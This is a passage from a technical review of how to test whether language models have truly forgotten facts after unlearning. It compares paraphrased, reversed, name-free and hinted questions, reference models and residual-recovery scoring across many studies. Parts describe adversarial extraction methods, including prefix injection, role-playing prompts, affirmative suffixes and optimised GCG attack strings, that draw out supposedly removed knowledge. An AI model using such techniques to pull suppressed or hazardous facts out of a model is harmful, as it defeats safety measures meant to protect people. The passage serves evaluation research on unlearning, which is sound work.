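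| Model | Direct | Paraphrase | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.926 | 0.894 | 0.904 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.791 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.513 | 0.538 | 0.711 |
| WISE | 0.676 | 0.629 | 0.555 |
| NEDS | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.275 |

Results on paraphrased and direct questions differed by at most 0.05 for every method, so unlearning on one wording carried over to similar wordings. On reversed questions, however, the model's overlap after NPO was still 0.791, compared with 0.365 on direct questions. NPO had penalised the model for producing one part of the fact, but the answer to a reversed question is the other part, which the training did not discourage.

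The contrast was even sharper for Mistral, which has seven billion weights. Gradient ascent reduced its overlap to 0.015 on direct questions and 0.029 on paraphrases, but its overlap on reversed questions rose slightly, from 0.636 to 0.678.

The perfect scores for NEDS warrant some caution. Dahal and colleagues found that the average probability the model assigned to the right answer fell from about 0.94 to 0.786 after NEDS, for both direct questions and paraphrases. A model that never writes the right answer but still assigns it this probability may have suppressed the fact rather than lost it, although the researchers conclude that NEDS removes knowledge.

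Khan and colleagues found a much larger effect of wording, which came from changing who wrote the questions. They trained GPT-2 Medium on TOFU and then tried to remove the answers to 184 questions. One treatment, Seed-Only, trained against only those 184 examples. Their own method, GraphSU, used the same training objective but also trained less strongly against up to 72 related examples, chosen with a graph of shared names, relations, answers and similar wording. They counted a reply as a leak if a program that compares the meanings of sentences rated its similarity to the right answer at 0.85 or higher.

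On the templates, GraphSU cut the leak rate from 93.3% to 46.8%. The rate fell for every type of prompt, and fell most, by 55 points, for reversed questions. On the 736 free-form questions, GraphSU did only slightly better than Seed-Only by the same measure, leaking in 93.5% of cases compared with 96.2%. A broader measure, which counted a leak if any of several detectors found one, gave 62.1% for GraphSU and 75.7% for Seed-Only, which is still a real improvement but much smaller than on the templates.

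The free-form test shows that judging a method by its developers' own templates can mislead, but the absolute leak rates are harder to trust. In a related run, the original model leaked in 91.3% of cases by the similarity measure and in only 37.7% by a stricter one. The similarity measure therefore probably accepts many replies that resemble the right sentence but get the fact wrong. The leak tables also have no reference model, and many TOFU answers are easy to guess.

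In the same study, the original model answered 342 of the free-form questions correctly. On these, the broader measure was 65.5% for GraphSU and 79.8% for Seed-Only, a few points higher than on the full set. Including questions that the original model could not answer had made both treatments look slightly better than they were.

### Thirteen methods on reworded questions

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built a benchmark called UGBench to test whether unlearning extends beyond the exact questions used in training. They tested 13 methods and concluded that all of them generalise poorly. In one example, a model treated with a method called ULD was meant to forget that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti writes French literature. It answered travelogue when asked what genre he is "most known for", but gave the right answer when asked for which genre he is "best recognized".

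On average, paraphrased questions do not always recover more than the originals. For TOFU, Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's own rewordings of 200 questions about ten authors. Word overlap was lower on the rewordings than on the original questions for all 13 methods. After gradient ascent it was 73.2% on the originals and 46.0% on the rewordings, and after ULD it was 94.5% and 49.7%. If unlearning had suppressed only answers to the original wording, the overlap should have been higher on the rewordings.

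The fall probably has two causes. TOFU models learn each fact in one wording, so they may recall it less well in another. They may also answer a reworded question with a reworded sentence, which lowers their ROUGE-L score even when the fact is right.

The evidence for poor generalisation is a comparison with a reference model that Wang and colleagues trained without data on the forgotten authors. The reference model gave the right answers to reworded questions an average probability of 12%, while none of the 13 unlearning methods brought this figure below 53%. The treated models had clearly kept much of the knowledge, but gradient ascent left a higher probability on the original wording (83%) than on the rewordings (60%). The unlearning was therefore incomplete for both wordings, which is a different problem from unlearning that works on one wording but not another.

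Their test on questions about the Harry Potter books has the same problem. GPT-4 reworded the questions from a one-line instruction. With every method, Llama 2's word overlap stayed above 84% on the reworded questions, but it was also above 87% on the originals. The methods had removed almost nothing, so there was little effect that could generalise to the rewordings. With seven of the methods, a reasoning model based on Llama leaked more on reworded questions, as expected, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. This effect is about the same size as in Dahal and colleagues' table.

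Replacing the subject's name changes a question more than rewording the rest of it. Wang and colleagues replaced "Prince Charles" with "Charles Philip Arthur George" and made similar substitutions in 73 questions. Twelve of the 13 unlearning methods left a word overlap of 86% to 97%, compared with 50% for the reference model. The other method, an instruction in the prompt to forget the subject, left an overlap of 65%. The results table has no scores for the same facts with the usual names, so it doesn't show how much of the leakage comes from the new name and how much from weak unlearning.

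### Questions without the name

Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, went further and removed the name. Each of their multiple-choice questions describes a person, called only "the subject", and asks which of several other facts is true of them. To answer, a model usually has to work out who the person is and then recall something else about them. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and roughly the same generation, because models had used pronouns and dates to eliminate options in earlier versions.

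The two researchers then unlearned Elon Musk from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. For the multiple-choice test, which described Musk without naming him, they kept only questions that the original model had solved by identifying him, so its starting score was 100%. After NPO, word overlap on direct questions about him fell from 0.311 to 0.112. The model still chose the right option in 64.9% of the multiple-choice questions, and 92.2% of its written reasoning named him. The training had discouraged answers to questions that contained his name, but the model could still identify him from a description and then recall another fact about him.

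In a separate check on 50 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly, the researchers told it not to mention the person's name in its reasoning. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 63%, which suggests that the model used the name as a step towards the answer.

For less famous people, by contrast, the treated model never named the person in its reasoning but still chose the right option in 60% to 90% of cases. Maharjan and Liu think that the model had linked one fact to the other without going through the name. Their results don't include a reference model, so some of these answers could also be good guesses from the wording of the options.

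There are other reasons to be careful with this result. The method that reduced direct recall most also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, and its accuracy on questions about other people fell to about three-quarters of its earlier level. Some of the fall from 100% to 64.9% may therefore be due to general damage. Gradient ascent barely changed the score on the direct test (0.311 to 0.272), so there was little forgetting for a description to get around. Each question also describes the person and offers possible answers, which puts the test somewhere between a paraphrase and a leading context. The result is good evidence that unlearning can depend on a name, but the leak rates are not directly comparable with those for simple rewordings.

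### The original model's own drop

Removing the name also made questions harder for untreated models. On little-known entertainers, Maharjan and Liu found that GPT-5.4 answered 77.6% of the questions with the name and 56.9% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 78.4% to 61.7%. On famous entertainers, both models lost less than two points. When a treated model fails a question about an obscure person without the name, the original model may have failed it too.

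Smaller changes in wording can also affect scores. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same English documents, but first translated one model's copy into Spanish and back, so that the two saw the same facts in different words. The models scored 72.3% and 70.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 44.5% and 40.1% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

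In a procedure called ParaEval, the researchers then had another language model write up to five new versions of every answer option, and scored each option by the version to which the tested model gave the highest probability. The gap on ARC-Easy shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1, and the gap on HellaSwag shrank from 4.4 to 1.3, with the other model now ahead. ParaEval also affected the results of open models with 70 and 120 billion weights, so the effect is not limited to small models.

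Janeiro and colleagues reworded the answers but not the questions, so their study does not measure how much accuracy drops when a question is reworded. They cite another benchmark, Brittlebench, in which changes to the prompt that kept its meaning lowered accuracy by up to 12%. A drop this large could hide the effect of unlearning on paraphrased questions or be mistaken for it.

Because the original model may also do worse on paraphrases, it needs to be tested on the same paraphrases, and the share of accuracy kept should be calculated separately for each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model answers 90% of direct questions and 60% of paraphrases, and that the treated model answers 30% of each. The treated model has kept a third of its accuracy on direct questions (30 ÷ 90) but half of its accuracy on paraphrases (30 ÷ 60). If it had answered only 20% of the paraphrases,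 it would seem to leak less on paraphrases than on direct questions, even though it had kept a third of its accuracy in both modes.

For Llama 3 after NPO, Dahal and colleagues' figures give 39% for direct questions, 45% for paraphrases and 88% for reversed questions. The correction changes little here, because the original model did almost as well on paraphrases as on direct questions. The same calculation is not possible for UGBench, whose results tables include the reference model but not the original one, so it is unclear how much of the lower overlap on TOFU's rewordings existed before unlearning.

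A tester with several paraphrases per fact must also decide how to combine the results. The average shows how often a user who tries one arbitrary wording would get the fact. Janeiro and colleagues use the best wording, arguing that a model must hold the knowledge if it assigns the right answer a high probability in any form. This suits a test for hidden facts better, but five wordings also give a model five chances to guess. ParaEval compensates by giving the wrong options the same number of versions. In a test with free-form replies, the reference model should answer the same five paraphrases, and the tester should sample five replies to the direct question so that both question types get the same number of attempts.

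## Questions with leading context

A treated model that fails both the direct question about Elin Varga and its paraphrases may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact but produce it only with a stronger cue. A leading context adds text that points towards the answer. That text can reveal almost nothing or nearly everything, and a correct answer after a slight cue is much stronger evidence of stored knowledge than one after a heavy cue. Testers therefore need to report how much their cue reveals.

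### A ladder of cues

The table orders cues by how much they help a model that has never come across Varga.

| Cue | Example | Help to a model without the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the same topic | "Mosses have no roots and take up water through their leaves. Where was Elin Varga born?" | None |
| True facts about the same person | "Elin Varga wrote *A Key to Northern Mosses* and taught botany for thirty years. Where was she born?" | Slight, since "Northern" suggests a region |
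| A narrowing hint | "Elin Varga's first paper thanked her Estonian schoolteachers. She was born in the city of" | Leaves a handful of cities |
| The first letter or token | "Elin Varga's first paper thanked her Estonian schoolteachers. She was born in the city of T" | Leaves Tartu, Tallinn and a few small towns |
| A proposed answer | "Was Elin Varga born in Tartu?" | Leaves yes or no |

A question that proposes the answer names the fact, so it falls outside the strict definition of a leading context. It is the upper limit of the ladder, because the model only has to agree. A multiple-choice question comes just below it, because it lists the right answer among wrong ones. The next section covers cues that reveal this much, including the first tokens of the answer. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) points out that first-token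 cues measure which continuation a model prefers, not what it can recall freely.

A narrowing hint improves a reference model's answers, and the size of the improvement measures how much the hint gives away. A true paraphrase does not improve them. Text about mosses also gives nothing away, but it changes the question's context rather than its wording.

If a prompt states the fact, as in "Elin Varga was born in Tartu. Where was she born?", a right answer shows only that the model can read the prompt. Models sometimes fail this test after unlearning. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives a case in which a small Gemma model, after each of three unlearning methods, answered wrongly even though the prompt contained the correct fact. Testers can use such prompts as a check. A model that can't repeat a fact from its prompt will probably miss a hinted question too, whatever its weights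 contain, so its failure under leading context is weak evidence that the fact was removed.

### Reaching a fact through related facts

A cue can bring out a fact by activating linked facts, by making a certain kind of answer likely, or by making the prompt unlike those used in the treatment. The best evidence for the role of linked facts comes from untreated models.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia text in which the fact appeared, cut off just before the answer. In one prompt the model had to finish the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a question at the end of the same text. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either prompt were right. They counted it as known if the model also passed four questions without the text, two asking for the fact and two reversing it. The strongest of the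 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26–34%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since a fact counted as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. The surrounding text could also have revealed the answers. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the text, and the smallest model they tested, with one billion weights, failed on 85% of the facts even when given the text, so the text alone was not enough for most of them.

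Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording in 104 comparisons between questions close to the Wikipedia wording and more natural ones. For these models, paraphrasing a direct question hardly made it a stronger test, but adding about a hundred words of the right context did.

The original text is a very strong cue. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used a weaker one, facts that the model itself had recalled. They tested models that can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. Although the questions were simple and needed no chain of deductions, the models were more likely to answer correctly with reasoning, even when they had up to 100 attempts per question.

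To find out why, they had a language model list the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. They removed any that repeated the question or linked it to either the right answer or Gemini's final answer. Then they switched reasoning off and gave Gemini the question and the remaining facts. As a control, they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length.

The control was necessary because meaningless text can help by itself. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. They attribute the gain to the extra tokens, which give the model room for more computation before it answers. On the first set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

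The model did considerably better with the facts than with the meaningless text on both sets of questions. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal, for example, it answered Jitari Malla without reasoning and gave the seventh king with the meaningless text. It answered Birendra when given the list of facts from its reasoning, which included the other kings but not that Birendra was the tenth. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming and compare it to how thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for people to recall.

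The added facts may have helped in ways other than prompting recall. The filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, because deleting every mention of the answer would have removed too much. Some lists may therefore still have contained the right name. A list of nine kings also rules out nine wrong answers. The model had produced the facts while working on the same question, so they may be better cues than a tester would think of.

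Reasoning texts with at least one false fact led to a right answer less often than those whose facts were all correct, at 26.4% against 41.4% on the first set of questions and 32.2% against 71.1% on the other. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. A tester who adds background about a person should therefore check that it is true. An outside auditor who has to guess at such details may lower the model's recall and mistake the drop for forgetting.

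Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, define when a cue has worked. For a fixed model M, a question q with the right answer a, and a set of added facts I, the facts have activated the answer if

M(q) ≠ a and M(q + I) = a

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the model saw up to ten loosely related facts both with and without the added facts. Because the model and the rest of the prompt stayed fixed, only the added facts can explain the change in its answers. But the change doesn't show whether the answer came from the model or from the added facts. A second model wrote the added facts and was rewarded whenever the fixed model then answered correctly, so including the answer would tend to be rewarded. As they describe it, the program that deleted facts containing the answer checked the related facts but not the added ones. To test for hidden knowledge, the definition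 must also require that a reference model given the same cue still fails.

### Changing the reply and the prompt

A leading context can also work without giving any information about the answer. An unfinished sentence is harder to refuse than a question, so a model trained to say that it doesn't know may complete the sentence when it would have declined the question. Testers sometimes also write the first words of the model's reply, which matters most for models trained to keep secrets, discussed in a later section. However, a chatbot may finish a sentence plausibly without mentioning the fact, so Calderon and colleagues added the version with a question at the end.

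A cue may also change which parts of the question the model uses. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much each word of a question contributes to an answer by removing the word and recording how far the probability of the answer fell. In one question, about the pay rise that nurses in Scotland accepted in 2023, the original model answered 6.5% and relied on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, the model answered 7% and no longer relied on those words. Across six unlearning methods and a set of questions about BBC news, models used much the same words as before unlearning in 69.6% of the questions they got right, but in only 35.4% of those they got wrong.

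Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence such as "Focus on [keywords] to answer", using keywords already in the question, so it gave the model no new information. On average, this recovered 51.2% of the lost answers about the news and 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books, compared with 33.8% and 15.3% for another recovery method. However, they tried many combinations of keywords for each question, and without a reference model that gets the same number of tries, it is hard to say how many of these answers the model recalled. The results still suggest that a tester can recover some facts by repeating words from the question.

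The treatments in that study used articles and book passages rather than questions, so the added sentence did not move the prompt away from wordings the model had learned to avoid. That explanation fits other treatments better, most clearly in a benchmark about famous people.

### RWKU's hints about famous people

*RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning; Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first unlearning tests to include hints. It covers 200 famous people, chosen by Wikipedia page views. Unlike TOFU's fictitious authors, these people were already in the models' training data. Developers get only a person's name and the original model, with no list of texts to forget. They usually have the model write texts about the person, then train against those texts.

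The benchmark has 13,131 prompts, which Jin and colleagues call probes: 3,268 sentences with a blank, 2,879 questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which try to draw out a fact that the model appears to have forgotten. They had GPT-4 write the prompts from Wikipedia and kept those that Llama 3 could answer.

The adversarial prompts come in nine kinds, which belong to different modes:

- *Background hint* puts information about the person before the question, and *in-context learning* puts a solved question about the same person there. Both are leading contexts, roughly at the level of true facts about the person.
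- *Synonym manipulation* replaces names with aliases, and *cross-lingual* prompts ask in French, German or Spanish. These are paraphrases.
- *Multiple choice* supplies the answer among others, and *reverse query* asks for the person instead of the fact.
- *Prefix injection* puts a command or request before the question, *affirmative suffix* puts an encouraging phrase after it, and *role playing* has the model answer as an expert. They add pressure or suggest a format, but no information.

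A paper's label for a question does not always identify the question's mode. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) labels as a prefix injection a prompt that begins "I've always found *The Green Mile* deeply moving" and then asks who wrote the novel. The answer is Stephen King, the person to be forgotten, so this is a reversed question with a friendly remark in front.

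The table gives the main results for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, as ROUGE-L recall percentages averaged over 100 people. The model was made to forget each person separately.

| Model | Fill-in | Question | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Instruction to forget | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 |
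| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the person with "I do not know the answer". Afterwards, the model's score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model had learned to decline questions, but the tester could still get the facts without giving a hint, by using a type of prompt that the training had left out.

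Every treated model scored higher on adversarial prompts than on plain questions. The original model did about equally well on both, so the difference remains when scores are taken as a share of the original model's. After gradient ascent, the model kept 41% of the original score on plain questions and 60% on adversarial prompts. The shares were 18% and 29% after refusal training, and 27% and 32% after NPO.

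These figures don't show what a leading context adds, because one column combines all nine kinds of prompt. When Jin and colleagues compared the kinds, the most effective were prefix injection, affirmative suffix, multiple choice and reverse query; the background hint was not among them. One possible reason is that a famous person's name is already enough of a cue, so a hint adds little. Hints might matter more for someone like Varga. Some of the success of multiple choice may come from guessing, and RWKU has no reference model to compare against, since nobody could retrain Llama 3 without data about these people.

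Researchers still use RWKU, but some use only part of it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes tests with all nine kinds of adversarial prompt for 100 people, while *RepSelect* (2026) uses only ten people and leaves out the adversarial prompts. Others have found faults in the prompts and scoring. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) found many duplicate and reworded plain questions. Removing these and limiting each person to ten questions left 1,702. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) relies on a judge model and keeps the word-overlap scores mainly for comparison with older work.

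The most serious criticism is that a model can score low and still reveal what it was trained to forget. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained Qwen models to forget the people in RWKU by rewarding different kinds of reply. For the model with three billion weights, a reward for avoiding a list of words lowered the RWKU forget score by 31.6 points, and a reward for refusing lowered it by 26.1 points. But a judge model found that the word-avoiding model still revealed facts about the person in 32.5% of its replies to questions kept out of training, while the refusing model revealed nothing. These figures are medians over ten people. An RWKU score, like any leading-context score based on overlapping words, therefore has to be read together with the replies.

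### When more context lowers recall

A stronger cue should, according to the ladder, always bring out at least as much as a weaker one. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained to forget 20 well-known algorithms on programming problems that require each algorithm. The models received no hint, a general hint about the approach, or an explanation of the steps. One small Qwen model succeeded in 30.1%, 38.8% and 72.5% of attempts at these three levels, and a Gemma model in 35.2%, 40.5% and 73.2%.

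Success rose with the amount of help on average, but not for every algorithm. Another Qwen model solved the problems for Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in 82.8% of attempts without a hint and 75.0% with the full explanation. The average rise is also poor evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model can work out an algorithm by reasoning, and given the steps, it only has to write the program. A model can't work out Varga's birthplace by reasoning alone, so tests of facts are easier to interpret than tests of algorithms, although a model can still guess a fact correctly.

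In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) studied whether a treated model recalls more when the prompt mentions people and things with many connections to the rest of the subject. They used two subjects, the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each, they built a graph linking names that appear together, either in the same chapter of the books or in Wikipedia articles about the senators. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 names and 35,922 links.

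They then gave every prompt a score for how many well-connected names it contains:

score = Σ (times the name appears in the prompt) × 0.85^h

The sum runs over all the names in the prompt, and h is the number of links between a name and the nearest of a few central names, such as Harry. A central name mentioned once adds 1 to the score, and a name two links away adds about 0.72.

Shah and colleagues compared two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. WHP, named after the paper "Who's Harry Potter?", retrains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's other output close to the original. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores produced more factual replies (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After WHP, the correlation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After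 GA+KL, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25).

To test whether the names caused the difference, the researchers had a language model rewrite prompts. For each subject, it added more names of people and things to 100 low-scoring prompts and made 100 high-scoring prompts vaguer. The table shows the share of factual content in the replies before and after the prompts were rewritten.

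| Change to the prompt | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| More connected names | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Fewer connected names | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Adding names greatly helped the WHP models and hurt the GA+KL models. Shah and colleagues' explanation is that WHP changes the reply but leaves the links between facts intact, so mentioning related names can still lead to the fact. Gradient ascent, they argue, damages weights that many facts on the subject share, and the best-connected facts depend on these weights the most. If so, WHP would be closer to what this report calls suppression, and GA+KL closer to removal.

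The effect may not be this large or this simple. The examples that Shah and colleagues give add facts, although they hold that rewriting changed only the wording. "Ted Kennedy voted against the bill, citing concerns about cost" became a sentence that names the 2003 Medicare act and three senators who joined him. One of the three, Paul Wellstone, died in 2002. The new prompts are therefore leading contexts, and at least one contains a false fact. Judging by the evidence in *Thinking to Recall*, that false fact could itself lower recall.

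The scoring may also have favoured certain prompts. The judge models were instructed to estimate what percentage of a reply is factual, and the instruction included neither the prompt nor a correct answer. A reply that repeats the names in a detailed prompt could count as recall, and so could a vague but true reply to a vague prompt. This might explain part of the rise under WHP, where the average over all Harry Potter prompts was only 14.8%. It doesn't explain why more names lowered the score under GA+KL.

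Another of their results is evidence against this. They had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt as if an official were asking, and these versions had the highest average score for connected names. If connected names reduce recall after GA+KL, these prompts should have done worse than the originals, but they did better by 5 to 17 points for all four models and both subjects. The claim of authority may have helped for other reasons, but then a tester can't predict the effect of a longer prompt from its names alone.

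Whatever the explanation, a leading-context test needs cues at several levels of detail, including short ones, along with the plain question. A tester who gave the GA+KL models only the more detailed versions would have measured 4% and 37%, while the vaguer versions of the same prompts reached 13% and 62%.

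## Telling recall from guessing and suggestion

When a treated model outputs "Tartu" only after a mention of Estonian schoolteachers, the answer may come from its weights or from the cue. To find out which, a tester first needs to know how much the cue reveals about the answer.

### Counting what a cue gives away

Information theory measures this help in bits. One bit cuts the number of equally likely possibilities in half. If Varga could equally well have been born in any of 32 cities, it takes 5 bits to single out the right one, since halving 32 five times leaves 1. A cue that leaves four cities has supplied 3 of those 5 bits:

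bits supplied = log₂(candidates before the cue ÷ candidates after it) = log₂(32 ÷ 4) = 3

A blind guess is now right 25% of the time instead of 3%.

Real candidates are rarely equally likely. A model that had never come across Varga would probably name Tallinn or Tartu, Estonia's two largest cities, long before Narva. If the cue raises its chance of saying Tartu from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2, the cue has supplied 4 bits about that answer, one more than counting cities would give. Measuring the guessing rate on a model is therefore safer than calculating it from a list.

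The guessing rate also affects how strongly a right answer suggests that the model stores the fact. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that stores the fact says Tartu 90% of the time, with or without the cue. A right answer to the plain question is then about 29 times as likely from this model as from one that guesses among 32 cities (90 ÷ 3.1). After the cue, it is only 3.6 times as likely (90 ÷ 25). A tester can make up for the weaker evidence by asking about more facts. Right answers about three unrelated facts, each after a cue like this one, would be about 47 times as likely from a model that stored all three as from one that guessed.

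### Optimised strings and hand-written cues

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a principle of *minimal information injection*, under which a test should add as little information as possible to the model. Otherwise a tester may teach the model the fact during the test and then report that unlearning failed.

Feng and colleagues' main example is Enhanced GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to put in front of every question. Earlier researchers had used a 100-token string, tuned on fewer than ten questions, to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. The test has fewer than 1,300 questions with four options each. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate that the right answers need about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The model's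 vocabulary has nearly 32,000 tokens, so each token can encode about 15 bits and the whole string about 1,500, which is enough to hold the answers.

A string can have room for the answers without containing them. Any 100 tokens have the same capacity, including a paragraph about mosses, and the search for the string used fewer than ten questions. To test whether a string can bring in knowledge, the researchers trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted. They tuned a string on that model using seven questions, then put it in front of the questions for the base model, which had not had the extra training. The base model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

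They conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set. But the string may instead have made the base model better at multiple-choice questions, and ruling this out would require a string tuned on the base model itself. This explanation fits another of their results, in which an Enhanced GCG string brought accuracy to 53.9% when they scored the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, but to only 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. The experiment therefore shows that an optimised string can raise a score without reviving a forgotten fact, but not how it does so.

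The estimate of 1,500 bits has little bearing on a single hand-written cue, because anyone can read the cue and judge which cities it leaves as possible answers. However, a tester writes a separate cue for each fact. At 3 bits per question, the cues for 400 questions supply 1,200 bits in total, not far from the figure that worried Feng and colleagues.

The objection therefore applies to cues that someone chose because they worked, as well as to narrowing hints and first letters. A tester who tries 32 versions of a prompt and keeps the one that produces "Tartu" can add as much as 5 bits of information this way, even if no version mentions Estonia. Zhang and colleagues' keyword search and Ying and colleagues' added facts both carry this risk.

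The objection does not apply to an unfinished sentence, a paragraph on the same topic or a keyword repeated from the question, if the tester fixes the rule for writing these prompts in advance and uses it for every fact. Prompts written this way contain no information about the individual answer.

Solved examples about other people are harder to classify. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. In each case the model did significantly better on held-out questions, although the training questions could not have taught it those facts. The benchmark evidently has patterns that hold across authors. A model learns less from five solved examples in a prompt than from training on 100 questions, but the examples could still teach it some of these patterns.

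Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add, and how they measured it. They admit that their own measures are rough. A tester who writes cues by hand can publish each one with the reference model's score on it.

### The reference model and residual recovery

To correct for what the cue and general knowledge give away, the tester subtracts the reference model's score from the scores of the original and treated models:

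residual recovery = (treated − reference) ÷ (original − reference)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original model answers 93% of questions correctly after a leading context, the treated model 48% and the reference model 20%. Residual recovery is (48 − 20) ÷ (93 − 20) = 28 ÷ 73, or 38%. If we didn't subtract the reference model's score, the treated model would seem to have kept 52% of its recall (48 ÷ 93), because the 20 points that any similar model could guess would count as memory.

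A value of 0% means the treated model does no better than a model that never had the facts, and 100% means the treatment did not change the score in that mode. Each mode needs its own reference score because a cue helps the reference model too. If the tester had reused the 3% expected from blind guessing among 32 cities, the result in this example would have been 50%. All three models must also get the same prompts, decoding settings, number of attempts and scoring.

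Reisizadeh and colleagues' retrained model was not the only one to guess many of TOFU's answers. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 400 direct questions about the authors in TOFU's forget set to a Llama model that had never been trained on that set. The model leaked the answer to 23.75% of them. GPT-4o judged each reply five times, and the majority verdict decided. It was instructed to count only specific information that nobody could infer from the question alone.

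One of these leaks was about how an invented writer's home city, Baku, inspired him. The TOFU answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life, and the reference model wrote of its "rich history, diverse culture, and lively atmosphere". The model had learned how TOFU's answers usually sound, so it could guess the answer to a vague question. A string match would probably have missed this leak, so the reference model's score depends on the judge as well as the model.

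The same study tested indirect questions, which GPT-4o wrote by removing the author's name and other identifying details. For example, "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" became a question about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". These questions are only loosely paraphrases because they replace the name with a description. The table shows the leak rates and the residual recovery calculated from them.

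| Model | Direct: leak rate | Direct: residual recovery | Name removed: leak rate | Name removed: residual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.25% | 100% | 15.60% | 100% |
| Reference model | 23.75% | 0% | 3.60% | 0% |
| NPO | 8.50% | −20% | 3.15% | −4% |
| RMU | 4.00% | −27% | 14.55% | 91% |
| Instruction not to reveal | 58.50% | 47% | 22.35% | 156% |

After RMU, the leak rate was lower on direct questions (4%) than on questions without the name (14.55%), but both rates were low. The contrast in residual recovery was much larger because, without the name, the treated model leaked almost as often as the original, which rarely answered such vague questions.

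Like RULE's very low leak rates, the negative values mean that the treated model failed to give answers that an ignorant model would have guessed. Kim and colleagues also measured how likely the reference model was to write each reply. On direct questions, this score was 0.86 for the reference model's own replies and 0.0001 for the RMU model's. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the RMU model replied with a jumble of unrelated words.

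A residual recovery above 100% means that the model leaked more than the original did. The model told to avoid the information may have leaked more because the instruction put some of that information in the prompt.

The formula is also less precise when the original and reference models score nearly the same. On the direct questions, a one-point change in leak rate changes residual recovery by 1.3 points. On the questions without the name, it changes residual recovery by 8 points, because the two models' scores differ by only 12 points. When that difference is close to zero, the question can't measure forgetting, because either the cue reveals too much or the original model recalls too little.

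### When nobody has a reference model

Reference models for facts from a full training corpus are rare because they take so much compute to train, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained some for the biology behind WMDP. They discarded documents about hazardous biology using a keyword list, followed in some versions by a trained classifier, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. They also trained one on the unfiltered data and released all the models, so researchers studying unlearning in this field can use the unfiltered model as the original and a filtered one as the reference.

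The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to rank the answers without seeing them listed together. But they did well on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer, as expected of any model that can use information in its prompt.

A filtered model is an imperfect reference because it may lack harmless biology that would help it guess. The researchers preferred to remove too much text rather than too little, and their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main round of training. If harmless biology was lost, the reference score would be too low and residual recovery too high.

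If no such model exists, an older one may work, as long as its training ended before the facts appeared. It should be about as capable as the model under test, because a weaker model guesses worse. This won't work for the people in RWKU, who were famous long before current models existed.

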